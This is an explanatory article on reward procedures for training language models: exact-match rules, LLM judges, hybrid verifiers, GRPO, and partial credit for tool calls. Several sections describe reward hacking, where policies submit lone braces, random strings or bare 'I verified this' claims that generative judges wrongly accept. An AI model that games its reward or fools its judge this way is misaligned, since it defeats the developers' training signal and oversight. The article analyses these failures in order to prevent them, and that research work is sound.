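# Learned judges, combined rewards and hand-written rules as training rewards for language-model agents

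## What is a reward in language-model training, and what can compute it?

Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a system makes an attempt, some procedure gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward attempts more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use this method after a model has learned to continue ordinary text. They use it to improve the model's mathematics, programming and conversation, and to train agents, which are language models that search the web, call software tools or operate a computer over many steps.

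The reward is the algorithm's only information about which outputs are good, so the choice of what computes it matters a great deal. A developer can write a rule, such as a program that compares the model's answer with a stored one, use a second model to judge the output, or combine several scores. Rules are predictable and take little compute, but they reject good answers that their programmer did not foresee. Judges handle unforeseen wording better, but they take more compute, and the model in training may happen to produce bad outputs that they score highly. The choice is starkest for structured outputs such as tool calls (machine-readable requests that name a program to run and fill in its arguments), because an exact-match rule is available there and a developer needs a reason to spend compute on anything else.

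### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. The policy receives a prompt, such as a maths problem, and writes several complete attempts at it. The attempts differ because the policy draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution. Each attempt is called a rollout; for an agent, a rollout is a whole sequence of actions. The reward procedure scores every rollout, the training algorithm uses the scores to update the policy's parameters, and the process repeats with new prompts. Training produces too many rollouts to score by hand. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, which comes to about 5.3 million scored rollouts (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

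A raw score means little by itself. A reward of 1 on a problem where every rollout earns 1 carries no lesson. Algorithms therefore work with the advantage, which is how much better a rollout scored than some expected level. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets that level from a second trained network, usually about as large as the policy. DeepSeek's researchers removed the second network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. If rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, its advantage is

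Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four rollouts in a group score 1, 0, 0 and 0, their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each of the other three gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update then makes the first rollout more probable and the other three less probable. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by three rather than four and equals 0.5 here, so the advantages become +1.5 and −0.5.

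In the simplest version, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a sound step in a failed attempt becomes less likely along with the rest. GRPO also restrains changes to the policy in two ways. It clips the ratio between a rollout's new and old probability, which limits how much the policy gains by moving far on one batch, and it subtracts a penalty as the policy drifts from a reference copy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

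If all four rollouts get the same score, every numerator in the formula is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies rare outcomes. With 0/1 rewards and a share p of the group rewarded, a rewarded rollout's advantage is √((1 − p)/p), which is 1.73 for one success in four and 3.87 for one in sixteen. This helps when the single rewarded rollout is correct, but training reinforces a wrong answer just as strongly if a faulty scorer rewards it.

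Group size matters more here than in PPO, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt. Some later variants drop the division, but the original formula is still in use. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, uses it with a reward of 1 if a rollout's answer is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise.

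### One question, four ways to score it

Suppose the prompt is "A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 17:10 the same day. How long is the journey?" and the stored reference answer is "3 hours". The table gives four possible rollouts and the scores that four reward procedures might return. The scores are illustrative, assuming the judges work reasonably well.

| Rollout | Exact match | Judge with reference answer | Judge without reference answer | Rubric |
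|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out the subtraction, answers "3 hours" | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Answers "180 minutes", no working | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.77 |
| Sets out the subtraction but slips, answers "2 hours" | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.23 |
| Writes "Let's solve this problem step by step." and stops | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.00 |

Exact match produces the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 in the worked example, so it pushes "180 minutes" down as far as "2 hours". The example of mismatched units comes from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a study of answer-checking in mathematics. Practical rule checkers go beyond comparing two strings and accept many equivalent forms that programmers have written in, but the list is never complete. Huang and colleagues also point out that whether 0.5π and 90° are the same angle depends on the problem.

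A rule can also compute a reward without comparing answers. For programming problems, DeepSeek ran the policy's code against a set of test cases. Such unit tests are still a rule reward, because a fixed program determines whether the code passes.

A judge that is given the reference answer only has to compare the rollout with it, not solve the problem. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which the judge receives the question, the rollout and the reference and returns YES or NO, which training converts to 1 or 0. In the train example, the four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which give advantages of +1 for the two correct rollouts and −1 for the two failures.

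Without a reference answer, the judge has to work out whether a response is correct, which is why the fluent wrong answer does so well in the fourth column. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reference helps on medical questions, where answers are long and no rule applies. A policy trained with a judge that marked each response from 1 to 10, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, reached 23.9% on a held-out part of HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. When the judge also saw a reference answer, the same kind of training reached 31.7%. The gap is wide, though it partly reflects one model's marking, because HealthBench also uses a model to mark responses.

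The last column uses a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge marks as met or not met. This one has two criteria: the answer equals three hours in any unit (weight 1.0), and the response sets out the calculation (weight 0.3). The score is the weighted share of criteria met, so the bare "180 minutes" earns 1.0 / 1.3. Gunjal and colleagues point out that exact match is a special case of a rubric, one with a single criterion.

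### Kinds of judge

The models that do this work differ in what they output and in what their makers trained them on.

A scalar reward model outputs one number on an open-ended scale. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labelled with the preferred response. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B is σ(R(A) − R(B)), where R is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A response that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model so that its score differences predict the labels. Because only differences matter,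 the scale has no fixed zero and no score that means "correct".

The labels can also come from a model. For the helpfulness reward model behind DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek had another of its models compare each pair of responses four times, randomizing their order each time to offset a bias towards one position. It then averaged the four verdicts and kept only the pairs with a clear difference, which left 66,000.

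A generative judge writes text, usually reasoning, before its verdict, while a discriminative judge outputs its verdict directly. Any capable chat model can serve as a generative judge with a suitable prompt, and developers can also train a model for the job. Huang and colleagues tested both types, including xVerify, a discriminative judge whose smallest version has half a billion parameters. Reasoning helps a judge when it takes several steps of algebra to show that two answers are equivalent, but the extra tokens add time to every rollout. Small generative judges can also reason their way to a wrong verdict on easy cases. Huang and colleagues found that these judges sometimes had lower recall alone than in a hybrid verifier, where a rule checks every answer first and the judge examines only those the rule rejects.

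### Wrong rewards and how to count them

On right-or-wrong tasks, a reward procedure can reward a wrong output (a false positive) or fail to reward a correct one (a false negative). False positives lower precision, which is the share of rewarded rollouts that are correct, and false negatives lower recall, which is the share of correct rollouts that are rewarded. The next table gives hypothetical counts for 1,000 rollouts, half of them correct.

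| Scorer | Correct, rewarded | Correct, not rewarded (false negatives) | Wrong, rewarded (false positives) | Wrong, not rewarded | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 430 | 70 | 2 | 498 | 99.5% | 86% |
| Lenient judge | 480 | 20 | 60 | 440 | 88.9% | 96% |

The strict rule's ratios are similar to measured ones. Huang and colleagues collected several models' responses to problems from four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o label each response as right or wrong. On a sample of 1,000, its labels agreed closely with human ones. Three widely used rule checkers had precision above 99% on responses from a strong reasoning model. Their recall averaged 86% and fell to 78% on the hardest dataset.

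Precision depends on the policy as well as on the scorer. With a weaker policy or harder prompts, only 100 of the 1,000 rollouts might be correct. If the lenient judge made mistakes at the same rates, it would reward 96 correct rollouts and 108 wrong ones, and its precision would drop from 89% to 47%. The strict rule's precision would still be about 96%. A judge's precision on a balanced test set can therefore overstate its precision on difficult problems.

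False positives and false negatives also affect a GRPO group differently. A false positive reduces the advantage of any correct rollout in the group, and it gives the wrong rollout a positive advantage unless every rollout is rewarded. A false negative on the only correct rollout leaves all four rollouts with zero reward, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If other rollouts reached the same answer in the accepted format, the rejected one gets a negative advantage, and the policy learns the format along with the mathematics.

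### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Counts like these describe a scorer at one moment, on one set of outputs, and training changes the outputs. Training optimises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for a quality nobody can compute directly. Ackermann and colleagues apply the term to reward models, rules and judges. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving the quality it stands for.

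*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies that the proxy ranks in one order and the true reward ranks in the opposite order. For example, suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms, even though the second does twice the work. If the proxy rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, but only because the robot chooses from a short list of fixed plans. The paper proves that when all randomized policies are allowed, a pair of rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a policy can't learn anything from a constant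 reward.

So nearly every useful reward, including hand-written rules, is hackable in theory. A developer needs to know whether training from a given starting model will produce a policy that earns high reward but does the task badly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking relative to the starting model, as optimisation that leaves the policy with a lower true reward than the base policy had. This is stricter than common usage. If a policy gains ten points of real accuracy and then loses five while its proxy reward climbs, it has not hacked the reward by this definition, though most engineers would say it had. Huang and colleagues use the looser sense. They compare the training reward with a second opinion from GPT-4o during the run and treat a widening gap as a warning sign of hacking.

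The true reward can also fall abruptly. In one run on grade-school arithmetic, Ackermann and colleagues trained a small policy against a somewhat larger judge, and the true reward collapsed even though the judge had the correct answers.

### From preferences to rules, and back to judges

Scalar reward models came first. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers trained them on people's choices between responses and used the scores to make chat models more helpful. *DeepSeekMath* also used a trained reward model to score its rollouts, even though its problems had checkable answers. Because an old reward model might not be good enough to score an improving policy, the paper also experimented with retraining the reward model during policy training, mixing in 10% of earlier data.

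A year later DeepSeek dropped the learned scorer for reasoning tasks. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with only two equally weighted rule rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* says the team avoided neural reward models because it had observed that they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the pipeline. This is one team's experience, not a controlled comparison. It also concerns learned scorers in general, and a judge that compares an answer with a reference has an easier task than a model that must estimate quality without one.

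DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to determine, and it had no rule for judging good writing. It still used learned, preference-based reward models to train the final DeepSeek-R1 model on general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement-learning stage, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

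Researchers have since gone back to using judges for tasks that rules cannot score. Gunjal and colleagues used them for medicine and science. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong model-based verifier becomes highly important in training when answers are harder to verify. The problem DeepSeek worried about has also recurred. In one of Zhao and colleagues' training runs, the judge had 72 billion parameters and a reference answer for every question, but the policy ended up writing little more than openers such as "Solution", and the judge kept rewarding it.

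## When the correct answer is known, does a judge train a better model than a rule?

Mathematics problems with stored answers are good for comparing judges with rules, because a developer can run the same training twice and change only the reward. In a paper first posted in May 2025 and extended for the EMNLP 2026 conference, Huang and colleagues tested rules and judges on fixed sets of answers, then trained the same policy with several of them. Placing a judge behind a rule produced a slightly better policy than the rule alone. But a judge that had improved in the fixed tests produced a worse policy on two of three datasets, because the policy learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted.

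### Correct answers that rules reject

How many correct answers a rule rejects depends heavily on the checker and the dataset. The table gives the recall of three common checkers on answers written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. Precision was 98% or higher in every case.

| Rule checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
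| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The first four datasets are mathematics, and the Verl checker's mean recall over them matches the 86% average that Huang and colleagues report. The last dataset adds subjects such as physics and finance, where answers are less regular, and all three checkers reject at least 40% of its correct answers.

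Some of the correct answers that the rule rejected take some mathematics to recognise. One problem is to count the points inside an n-sided polygon where its diagonals cross, if no three diagonals meet at one point. Every choice of four corners gives one crossing, so the reference answer is the number of ways to choose four corners from n. The model wrote n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, which is the same quantity multiplied out, and the rule marked it wrong.

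Huang and colleagues also found that a rule's recall falls as the policy gets stronger. A likely reason is that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more often formulas that can be written in several ways. Even if recall stays constant, false negatives make up a growing share of the zero scores as the policy improves. With a rule that has 86% recall and no false positives, about 3% of the rollouts that score zero are actually correct when 20% of all rollouts are correct. When 80% of all rollouts are correct, that share is 36%.

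Better programming could remove part of the problem without a judge. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote thousands of reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning and gave them to four rule checkers. The checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the rewritten answers. With the default settings of Hugging Face's Math-Verify library, 93% of the wrongful rejections came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. These rates don't carry over to training, since a policy doesn't produce every variant equally often, and Xin trained no models. Still, tidying the strings seems worth trying before adding a judge. Rules can also accept wrong answers. One of the four checkers allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000.

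### Putting a judge behind the rule

A hybrid verifier extracts the final answer from a rollout and applies the rule. If the rule accepts the answer, the reward is 1 and the judge never runs. Otherwise the judge receives the answer and the reference, and its verdict becomes the reward. In the train example, "3 hours" passes the rule, while "180 minutes" and "2 hours" go to the judge.

Since either part can grant the reward, adding the judge can only add acceptances. Hugging Face's rule accepted 93.5% of the correct DeepScaleR answers, and adding a small judge behind it raised this to 96.8%, recovering about half of what the rule had missed. Precision fell from 99.5% to 98.6%. The judge can't reverse the rule's acceptances, so an off-by-one fault like the one Xin found would remain in the hybrid. The rule doesn't protect against the judge's faults either, because a nonsense answer that fails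 the rule goes to the judge, which could accept it.

For the training runs, Huang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters. Each batch had 1,024 problems with eight rollouts per problem. The team tried three generative judges behind the Hugging Face rule, each with 1.5 billion parameters:

- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general reasoning model with no extra training as a judge (the "untuned judge" below);
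- the same model after Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned it to check answers (the "fine-tuned judge");
- general-verifier, which another team had trained to check answers in many subjects.

The table shows the score of the best checkpoint (saved copy of the policy) from each run. For the two mathematics datasets, the score is average accuracy on six benchmarks, from grade-school word problems to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). For WebInstruct-Verified, it is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

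| Reward | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rule and untuned judge | 57.3 | not run | not run |
| Rule and general-verifier | close to the untuned judge | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rule and fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The most successful hybrid beat the rule by 2.3 points on DeepScaleR, 1.9 on Skywork-OR1 and 3.6 on WebInstruct-Verified. As expected, the gain was largest on the dataset where the rule had the lowest recall. However, the same team made WebInstruct-Verified and general-verifier, the hybrid's judge, which may have given the judge an advantage there. All three gains are small compared with the 14 points that the rule alone added on DeepScaleR.

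Part of the DeepScaleR gain may also come from how Huang and colleagues marked the benchmarks. They first used a rule, which can penalise a policy for the format of its answers, and then had GPT-4o mark the answers again. On Minerva Math, which contains university-level science and mathematics problems, GPT-4o's marking raised the untrained model's score from 25.7% to 39.0%. The policy trained with the untuned judge led the policy trained with the rule alone by 41.2% to 37.5% when the answers were marked by rule, but trailed it by 50.0% to 53.3% when GPT-4o marked them.

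Both policies averaged about 68% on the four larger benchmarks when GPT-4o marked the answers. The hybrid's remaining advantage came from two small competition sets, mainly AIME 2024, where it scored 20.4% and the other policy scored 15.3%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and sampling each one 32 times doesn't make them more representative. The evidence for a general improvement is therefore weaker than the 2.3-point average lead suggests.

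The judge made training take 25.7% longer. A run took about three days on 32 H100 processors, so the judge added more than half a day. *TinyV* (2025) reports that large judges are good at finding correct answers that a rule has rejected, but are too slow and expensive to use throughout training. It also uses a hybrid, with a small judge trained on real and artificial examples of such rejections.

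Other researchers use a judge but don't let it set the reward. *StudyBench* (2026), which tests whether models can gain olympiad-level ability from textbooks, marks answers with a hybrid of a rule and a judge. Of 6,720 answers from an eight-billion-parameter model, the rule accepted 739 and the judge another 1,753. If all of the judge's acceptances were right, the rule's recall was only about 30%. *StudyBench* still uses the rule alone as the training reward, because of its precision, and keeps the judge for the leaderboard. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the rule also sets the reward, and a judge only estimates how often the rule rejects correct answers.

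### The judge that improved in tests and failed in training

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their judge to make its reasoning shorter and more focused. They used the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to generate eight answers to each of 1,000 DeepScaleR problems, and had GPT-4o mark them. The small judge then marked the same answers several times, and the team trained it on about 20,000 of its own written judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts.

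Tuning the judge improved its results in the fixed tests, and those results gave no reason to avoid using it. On DeepScaleR answers, tuning raised the judge's recall on its own from 77% to 89%, with almost no change in precision. When the judge ran after the rule, recall was slightly higher with the tuned judge (97.3%) than with the untuned one (96.8%).

During training on DeepScaleR, the reward surged after about 450 iterations, but benchmark accuracy fell and training eventually collapsed. At each saved checkpoint, the team had also drawn 1,000 training problems, generated answers with the current policy and asked GPT-4o to mark them. GPT-4o's score did not rise with the training reward. When the reward came from the rule alone or the untuned judge, it stayed close to GPT-4o's score.

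The policy had started to give a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long string of random characters as its final answer. In one example, the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy submitted only a brace. The judge's reasoning treated the brace as a set containing 0.3, a number taken from the reference answer, and then treated a set with one element as equivalent to that element. In another example, the judge copied out the random string and labelled it equivalent to 2,039,191 with no further reasoning.

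The same thing happened on the other two datasets. The scores separated at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and about step 200 on WebInstruct-Verified, where the gap reached roughly 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy trained on WebInstruct-Verified ended up slightly worse at science questions than before training. The 55.6 for DeepScaleR looks acceptable only because it comes from the best checkpoint, and the last checkpoint was much worse.

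Huang and colleagues conclude that tests on fixed answers do not show how reliable a judge will be during long training. The answers in their judge's fine-tuning data came from a strong model trying to solve the problems, so they probably included few lone braces or random strings. The comparison with the untuned judge is flawed, however, because only the prompt for untuned judges included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers such as a random string. Fine-tuning may therefore not be the only cause of the reward hacking. General-verifier had also been fine-tuned, and Huang and colleagues detected no reward hacking in their runs with it.

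*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for judges that check for cheating on programming tasks. The judges scored about equally before training, but the more capable ones remained more effective during it.

### Is a judge safer if it doesn't reason?

To look for the judges' weak spots directly, Huang and colleagues wrote 13 kinds of worthless answer, including single symbols, random characters, fake system messages and bare assertions of correctness. They paired these answers with about 471 DeepScaleR problems and counted how often each judge accepted them. The table shows results for some of the judges, and its last column covers answers such as "The answer is correct. I verified this by checking step by step", which never state a result.

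| Judge | Type | All 13 kinds | Random characters | Claims of having checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned judge, 1.5B | generative | 12.3% | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuned judge, 1.5B | generative | 18.8% | 10.6% | 27.6% |
| General-verifier, 1.5B | generative | 7.7% | 18.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | generative | 12.0% | 5.1% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | generative | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| xVerify, 0.5B | discriminative | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
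| xVerify, 3B | discriminative | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

The two discriminative judges accepted almost nothing. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that these judges write no reasoning for a misleading claim to disrupt. A judge that reasons in writing continues from the text it is given, so if that text includes a claim that someone has already checked the answer, the judge may reason as if the claim were true.

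The team then trained a policy using the rule followed by the three-billion-parameter xVerify as the reward. The training reward and GPT-4o's score stayed within 0.004 of each other through step 550. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7% at step 550 and did not collapse late in training. The 21.7% is about as good as the best result with the untuned generative judge, and it came from the last checkpoint rather than a selected one.

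The result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Training data and general ability also matter. The xVerify judges were trained on about 190,000 examples and the fine-tuned generative judge on 20,000. Qwen2.5-72B, a large general chat model, also rejected nearly all of the worthless answers, while the mathematics version of the same size accepted 12% of them. The probe also doesn't reliably predict which flaws a policy will exploit in training. The untuned judge accepted random characters twice as often as the fine-tuned one, yet the policy trained with it never exploited this.

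Some evidence from tasks without checkable answers points the other way. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found severe reward hacking with judges that did not reason. Policies trained with reasoning judges also improved according to a much larger model used as the gold standard. They improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, which the paper attributes to the policies finding strategies that earned high rewards. Because the gold standard was itself a language model, its scores can't rule out that some of those strategies fooled both judges.

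The two findings may be compatible. When a judge only has to compare a short answer with a reference, much of the reasoning it writes is a chance to make mistakes. On open-ended responses, a judge that can't reason may judge by surface features. This is a guess, since none of these studies tested judges with and without reasoning on both kinds of task. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* also found no consistent effect from reasoning, which helped one large judge and hurt another.

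For short mathematical answers, Huang and colleagues' results support applying a rule first and then a discriminative judge. They also support testing the judge on worthless answers before training and having a separate model mark samples from every checkpoint. The separate marking matters most because it caught a failure that the fixed tests had missed.

### Larger judges and harder answers

Huang and colleagues' evidence has clear limits. The policy had seven billion parameters, the judges used in training had at most three billion, and the tables report one run per setting. Most of the answers were short. GPT-4o labelled the fixed tests and the fine-tuning data and was also the outside check, so a systematic error in its judgments could have affected all three. Two classmates of the researchers checked GPT-4o's labels, but only on ordinary answers, not on answers from a policy that could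 earn reward by fooling a judge.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects*, from Meta's research laboratory and two universities, extends the comparison to a larger judge and longer answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, with rewards from Math-Verify, general-verifier or GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They tested each reward on two training datasets, DeepScaleR and their own Principia Collection, whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions. The table gives the average score over several mathematics and science benchmarks. The model scored 13.31 before training.

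| Training data | Math-Verify (rule) | General-verifier | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 28.67 | 29.93 | 30.45 |
| Principia Collection | 16.30 | 9.54 | 31.80 |

On DeepScaleR, training with the large judge raised the score 1.8 points more than training with the rule, close to the difference Huang and colleagues found with a much smaller judge. When the answers are mostly numbers, a rule already gives most of the improvement that a judge would. On the Principia Collection, training with the rule raised the untrained model's score by only three points, while training with the large judge raised it by more than eighteen.

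Training with general-verifier as the judge lowered the policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.5% to 0.42%. On 168 difficult comparisons with human labels, general-verifier had agreed with people 83% of the time, against 95% for GPT-OSS-120B. The two judges rejected correct answers at about the same rate (recall was 93% for general-verifier and 92% for GPT-OSS-120B), but general-verifier accepted more wrong ones (precision was 83%, against 97%).

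*Reasoning over mathematical objects* draws too broad a lesson from one judge when it concludes that even slight imperfections in a verifier can badly damage training. The harm from errors also depends on whether they are random or follow a pattern that the policy can learn. General-verifier accepted more than a quarter of the "I have checked this" answers in Huang and colleagues' probe, so the failing policy may have exploited a similar weakness, but *Reasoning over mathematical objects* doesn't show what that policy wrote.

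The judge's advantage also looks smaller if the developer can choose the training data. A developer with only a rule could train on DeepScaleR instead of the Principia Collection and reach 28.67, which is 3.1 points below the Principia run with the large judge. The judge matters much more when the goal is to produce complex expressions and the training data must contain them.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* also reports separate experiments in which training a judge helped. The researchers trained judges on responses sampled from the policy itself, with labels from a stronger model or verifier. These judges worked better as a source of rewards than judges trained on other models' responses or GPT-OSS-120B without judge training. Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned their judge on another model's answers, which may help explain why it handled its policy's later answers poorly.

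Two further studies support using a judge, with reservations. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) introduces a family of judges that use tools to check scientific calculations. It found that policies trained with Math-Verify did worse than those trained with its own judges under identical settings. The researchers were testing their own judges, but the result points in the same direction as the others. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyBench*, compared judges on fixed answers from several scientific fields. Specialised judges were the most accurate, with the best reaching 96.48% in chemistry, but they missed more correct answers than general models did. General models were less consistent. Both kinds were sensitive to input format and transferred poorly between fields, so a developer who moves a judge from mathematics to another subject needs to test it again there.

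## Is exact match the right reward for tool calls and other structured outputs?

Tool calls seem to suit rule rewards better than mathematics does. A mathematical answer can take many equivalent forms, but a program can check a tool call part by part, comparing the tool's name and then each parameter's name and value. Two research teams trained models on such comparisons and gave opposite advice on whether to reward partly correct calls. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in how capable their models were at the start and which parts of a call received credit.

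### One date, four scores

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight from London Heathrow to New York JFK on 3 November 2026. The reference call names the tool `book_flight` and sets `origin` to "LHR", `destination` to "JFK" and `date` to "2026-11-03". The policy makes the same call but writes the date as "3 November 2026". The table compares this call with a perfect one and with one for the wrong day. Partial credit is the total number of points divided by five, with one point for the tool name, one for the parameter names and one for each of the three values. The judge's scores are illustrative.

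| Date in the call | Exact match | Partial credit | Run the call and check the booking | Judge with the reference call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2026-11-03" | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| "3 November 2026" | 0 | 0.8 | 1 if the tool can read the date, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| "2026-11-04" | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Exact match gives the unusual date format and the wrong day the same score of zero. Whether that is fair depends on the tool. If the airline's system accepts only the year-month-day form, the call would fail, and the policy should learn to avoid the unusual format. If the system reads any common date format, the zero is a false negative, like the ones that mathematics checkers produce.

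Partial credit doesn't distinguish between the two calls either, but it scores both higher than a call to the wrong tool. This gives a weak policy a signal to learn from before it can produce a perfect call.

Running the call tests the date format, because the tool either accepts the date or returns an error. The airline must be simulated, since training on a real one would mean buying millions of tickets. The program must also inspect the booking, because the call for 4 November runs without any error.

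The judge accepts "3 November 2026" because it is the same day as the reference date. This is a false positive if the tool can't read that format. A judge that also receives the tool's description might avoid this, but only if the description states the format. If the tool accepts several formats, a few lines of code that convert every date to one format before the comparison would fix exact match's false negative without a judge.

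### How partial credit works

*ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of partial-credit rewards. Its reward has two parts. The format score is 1 if the output contains all the required sections, such as reasoning and tool call, in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness score compares the policy's calls, P, with the reference calls, G, in three ways.

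The first comparison is the overlap between the two sets of tool names, N_P and N_G:

r_name = (number of names in both sets) / (number of names in either set)

The next is the overlap between parameter names, which the program computes in the same way for each reference call and then adds up:

r_param = sum over reference calls of (parameter names in both calls) / (parameter names in either call)

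The last, r_value, is the number of parameters whose values are identical to the reference values. If there are several calls, the program pairs the policy's calls with the reference calls in whichever way gives the highest total, R_max. The highest possible total is

S_max = 1 + number of reference calls + number of parameters in all reference calls

and the correctness score rescales the result to run from −3 to 3:

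R_correct = 6 × R_max / S_max − 3

Adding the format score gives a final reward between −3 and 4. The flight call with the unusual date earns 4 of 5 possible points, with 1 for the tool name, 1 for the parameter names and 2 for the values. Its correctness score is 6 × 4/5 − 3 = 1.8, and the format score of 1 brings its final reward to 2.8.

GRPO then compares this reward with the others in the group. Suppose all four rollouts in a group make the date mistake, and two of them also leave out the destination. Those two earn 1.2 and the other two earn 2.8. The advantages are −1 for the lower pair and +1 for the higher pair, so the policy learns to include the destination. It also learns to write "3 November 2026", which appears in both of the better rollouts. With exact match, all four rollouts would earn the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from this group.

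If one rollout in the group is perfect, exact match gives a call with the wrong date format an advantage of −0.58, the same as the failed answers in the train example, so training makes that mistake less likely. Under Qian and colleagues' reward, if the group's rewards are 4, 2.8, 2.8 and 1.2, the two calls with the wrong date format score 2.8 and get an advantage of +0.10. Partial credit can therefore slightly reinforce a near miss even when the policy has found the right answer.

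Read literally, the formulas also give substantial reward to a call to the wrong tool. A call to `search_flights` with the right three parameters would book nothing, but it would lose only the point for the tool name and so also earn 2.8. *ToolSample* (2025), which divides the reward similarly, gives credit for parameter names only when the tool name is correct.

### What happened when the credit became stricter

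Qian and colleagues trained their models on 4,000 examples from three public collections of tool calls, with four rollouts per prompt. They split longer conversations into single steps, each with its own reference calls. For the comparison of rewards they used three small models and made the correctness score stricter in stages:

- **overlap**, the reward described above;
- **exact names**, where the tool names and each call's parameter names must match completely to earn their points, but each value still earns credit separately;
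- **exact parameters**, where each call's parameter names and values earn credit only if all of them match;
- **all or nothing**, where the whole set of calls must match the reference.

The scores below are overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark of tool calls.

| Model | Before training | Overlap | Exact names | Exact parameters | All or nothing |
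|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.41% | 46.20% | 40.71% | 37.65% | 36.72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.09% | 44.10% | 39.82% | 38.62% | 35.95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.04% | 52.98% | 52.06% | 51.36% | 51.40% |

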